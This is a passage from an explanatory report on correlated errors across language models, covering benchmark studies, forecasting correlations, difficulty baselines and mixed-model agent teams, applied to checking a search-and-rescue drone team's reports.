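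Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different coding product didn't prevent this mistake. When both programs in a pair had failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 55% of pairs from different products and 65% of pairs from the same product.

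Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### When two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for shared mistakes across more than 350 models. It used three datasets: 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

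When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Asking whether two models gave the same wrong answer is a stricter test than asking whether both were wrong. Suppose two agents both miss the hiker under the grey blanket. If one reports a rock and the other a log, their disagreement gives the orchestrator a reason to send a drone back. If both report a rock, they appear to confirm each other. The test also excludes questions on which two good models agree because both are right. It adds nothing when only two answers are possible, such as "clear" and "not clear", because two agents that are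 both wrong must then agree.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face questions. A shared architecture, which the researchers knew only for the Hugging Face models, added about 8 points. Models of similar size also agreed more. Accuracy mattered most on Helm. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from different developers agree on 60% of the questions they both miss, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. A team that picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety in mistakes than it expects.

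*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models that judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, meaning a model anyone can download, was only 0.07. Even so, adding open-weight models didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

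An agent that checks other agents' work is also less reliable when it shares their errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

### Forecasts from three companies' models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. By the formula for the effective number of agents, three forecasters with correlations this high are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

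The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and extremely confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as with them. The filter would miss a question whose outcome only one or two of the models had learned.

A more serious problem is that the study defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief, because both would miss by the same amount in the same direction each time. The figure of 0.77 therefore reflects both shared misconceptions and events that were hard to predict.

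The "limits of bias transmission" in the paper's subtitle refer to transmission from models to people. Spiro tested whether human forecasters on Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models', but no significant effect remained after Spiro accounted for movement towards the true outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the models had no influence. Because it involved skilled human forecasters, it also provides little evidence about whether one drone's agent would adopt another's mistake.

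### How much agreement to expect anyway

The main objection to all these studies is that models can agree for harmless reasons. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that agreement can only be called "too much" relative to a chosen baseline, and that the result also depends on which models and questions the analyst includes. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the study of 350 models.

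The baseline matters because models tend to miss the same hard questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and within each half their mistakes are independent. Each model misses 40% overall, so an analyst who ignores difficulty would expect both to miss the same question 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. They actually do so (0.1² + 0.7²) / 2 = 25% of the time. The difference in difficulty alone produces a correlation of (0.25 − 0.16) / 0.24, or about 0.38, between their errors. Begin and colleagues measured nearly the same correlation, 0.396, between different models on quiz questions.

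*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also points out that some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 70% of mistaken models choose one wrong option and 15% choose each of the other two, two independent models will pick the same wrong option 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time when both are wrong. The 60% agreement on Helm would then be much less remarkable than it is against the 33% expected if all three wrong options were equally tempting.

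When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had no separate measure of difficulty, so they estimated it from how many models missed each question. If every model mistakes grey blankets for rocks, this method classifies pictures of grey blankets as hard, and the shared error doesn't show up in the results.

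Whether models appear to share errors depends on which models are compared. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated. The correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which succeeded on some questions that OpenAI's missed. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when the available models are most alike. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

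Given this objection, the Helm models may be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so similar that their similarity can't be detected from the data. On the Hugging Face questions, some similarity remains. The models there fall into two groups, which match developer and model family more closely than overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoids part of the circularity by using disagreement among people to measure difficulty. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions. Pairs that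 people find easy can still be hard for every language model, so difficulty could still explain most of the shared errors, but this result makes that less likely.

The evidence that copies of one model share more errors than different models do is also fairly strong, because researchers can measure both on the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that errors in rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Question difficulty raises both correlations, so it can't easily explain the whole difference.

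Knight and Leveson's finding also holds. They tested the assumption that each program was equally likely to fail on every input, and their data contradicted it. They suggested that this might be because some inputs were harder than others. For a team that relies on voting, a picture that every model misreads because it is hard is as dangerous as one they all misread because of similar training. The distinction matters more to a designer who wants to know whether another model would help, since one from a new developer may not share a training flaw but still can't detect a hiker who isn't visible in the picture.

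### What a lower correlation is worth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates accuracy from correlation. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two agents check whether sector 5 is clear, and each misses a hiker 10% of the time. If they are copies of the same model and their errors have the 0.679 correlation from the prediction-market study, both miss the hiker 0.01 + 0.679 × 0.09 = 7.1% of the time. With two different models and a correlation of 0.396, this falls to 4.6%. But if the second model is weaker and misses 20% of hikers, both miss the hiker 6.8% of the time, and at 22% the mixed pair does no better than the two copies.

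Gorbett and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 15 open-weight models, using small classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it judged a statement true. Choosing two models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. With one kind of classifier, the share of false statements that both models judged true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular pair mattered much more than the family. All these pairs were made up of different models, and replacing an exact copy with a different model should bring a larger gain.

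Correlations between pairs of models also can't show how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have got those right. Chen also found that a varied group beat a group of similar models of the same quality, but combining models rarely beat the best single model.

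### Experiments with mixed teams

Teams that mix different models do best when they are answering questions and software can tally their answers. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), eight-agent teams using a mix of models scored up to 14.3 percentage points higher on logic questions than teams using only the best single model. That is the largest gain on one benchmark, so it is not a good estimate of the usual gain.

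Smaller changes in independence are more common. In teams of 30 agents, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing models raised the effective number of agents from 1.12 to 1.34 on difficult general-knowledge questions and from 1.79 to 2.25 on arithmetic. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method that measures each candidate model's accuracy and how much its errors overlap with the others' before choosing a team. Teams chosen this way consistently did better than teams chosen by accuracy alone.

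The results are less favourable when agents must work together in a changing world, which is harder. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, placed teams of three agents in ALEM, a simulated survival game. Some jobs require several agents to act on the same target at once, and others require one agent to finish, within a short time, what another has started. The researchers compared the scores of six mixed teams with the average score of the same models when each played alongside copies of itself.

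All six mixed teams scored lower on jobs that needed coordination, by an average of 3.3 points on a scale where 100 is the maximum reward. Five of the six scored higher on ordinary jobs, and the average gain was 1.1 points. In the worst case, a team of one Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination. Teams made up of copies of just one of these models had scored 17.5, 9.5 and 8.8, all above 5.0, so a weak teammate can't be the whole explanation. Giving the same three models different roles raised the mixed team's score to 8.6.

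Tessera and colleagues suggest that agents running on different models may communicate differently or plan different distances ahead. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and the researchers call their results from six teams initial evidence. Still, ALEM is the test here that most resembles coordinating a drone team, because its agents must move to the right place and act at the right time.

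### Mixing models in a drone team

For the valley search, these results favour checking pictures with a second model over running a different model on every drone. The drones' agents could all run on one model, since mixing models may make coordination worse. A different model could examine the pictures behind each report that a sector is clear, without seeing the first agent's conclusion. Software, rather than an agent, should compare the two answers and send a drone back when they disagree, because an agent that reads another's answer may give up its own correct one.

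The second model must be good enough to justify the extra work. A small model that fits on board a drone may make different mistakes only because it makes more of them, and each false alarm uses flight time. If the better model runs on the ground, the check depends on a radio link. Weaker models can also cause problems in other roles, as the scaling study found when it replaced the hub or the subordinates.

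Mixing models also requires more testing. With one model, engineers have one combination of sender and receiver to examine. With three models they have nine, because an agent running any of the three can send messages to an agent running any of the three, and an update to one model changes five of the nine. An order such as "hold unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" would need testing with every model that might interpret it.

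Some errors would remain whichever models the team used. Agents from three companies would all plan from the map with the missing strip and read the false entry for sector 5 in the shared table. They might also misinterpret an order in the same way, much as agents from different coding products made the same circle mistake when working from one specification. A thermal camera or a flight log could help more than a third model, because it adds evidence that the pictures and the table don't contain.

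The test with recorded pictures suggested for copies of one model can also show whether a second model is worth buying. If two copies of the first model both miss 71 of a thousand partly hidden people, and both models in a mixed pair miss only 46, using the second model in place of one copy reduces the number of people missed by 25. The engineers can weigh that gain against the false alarms the second model adds on pictures of empty ground.
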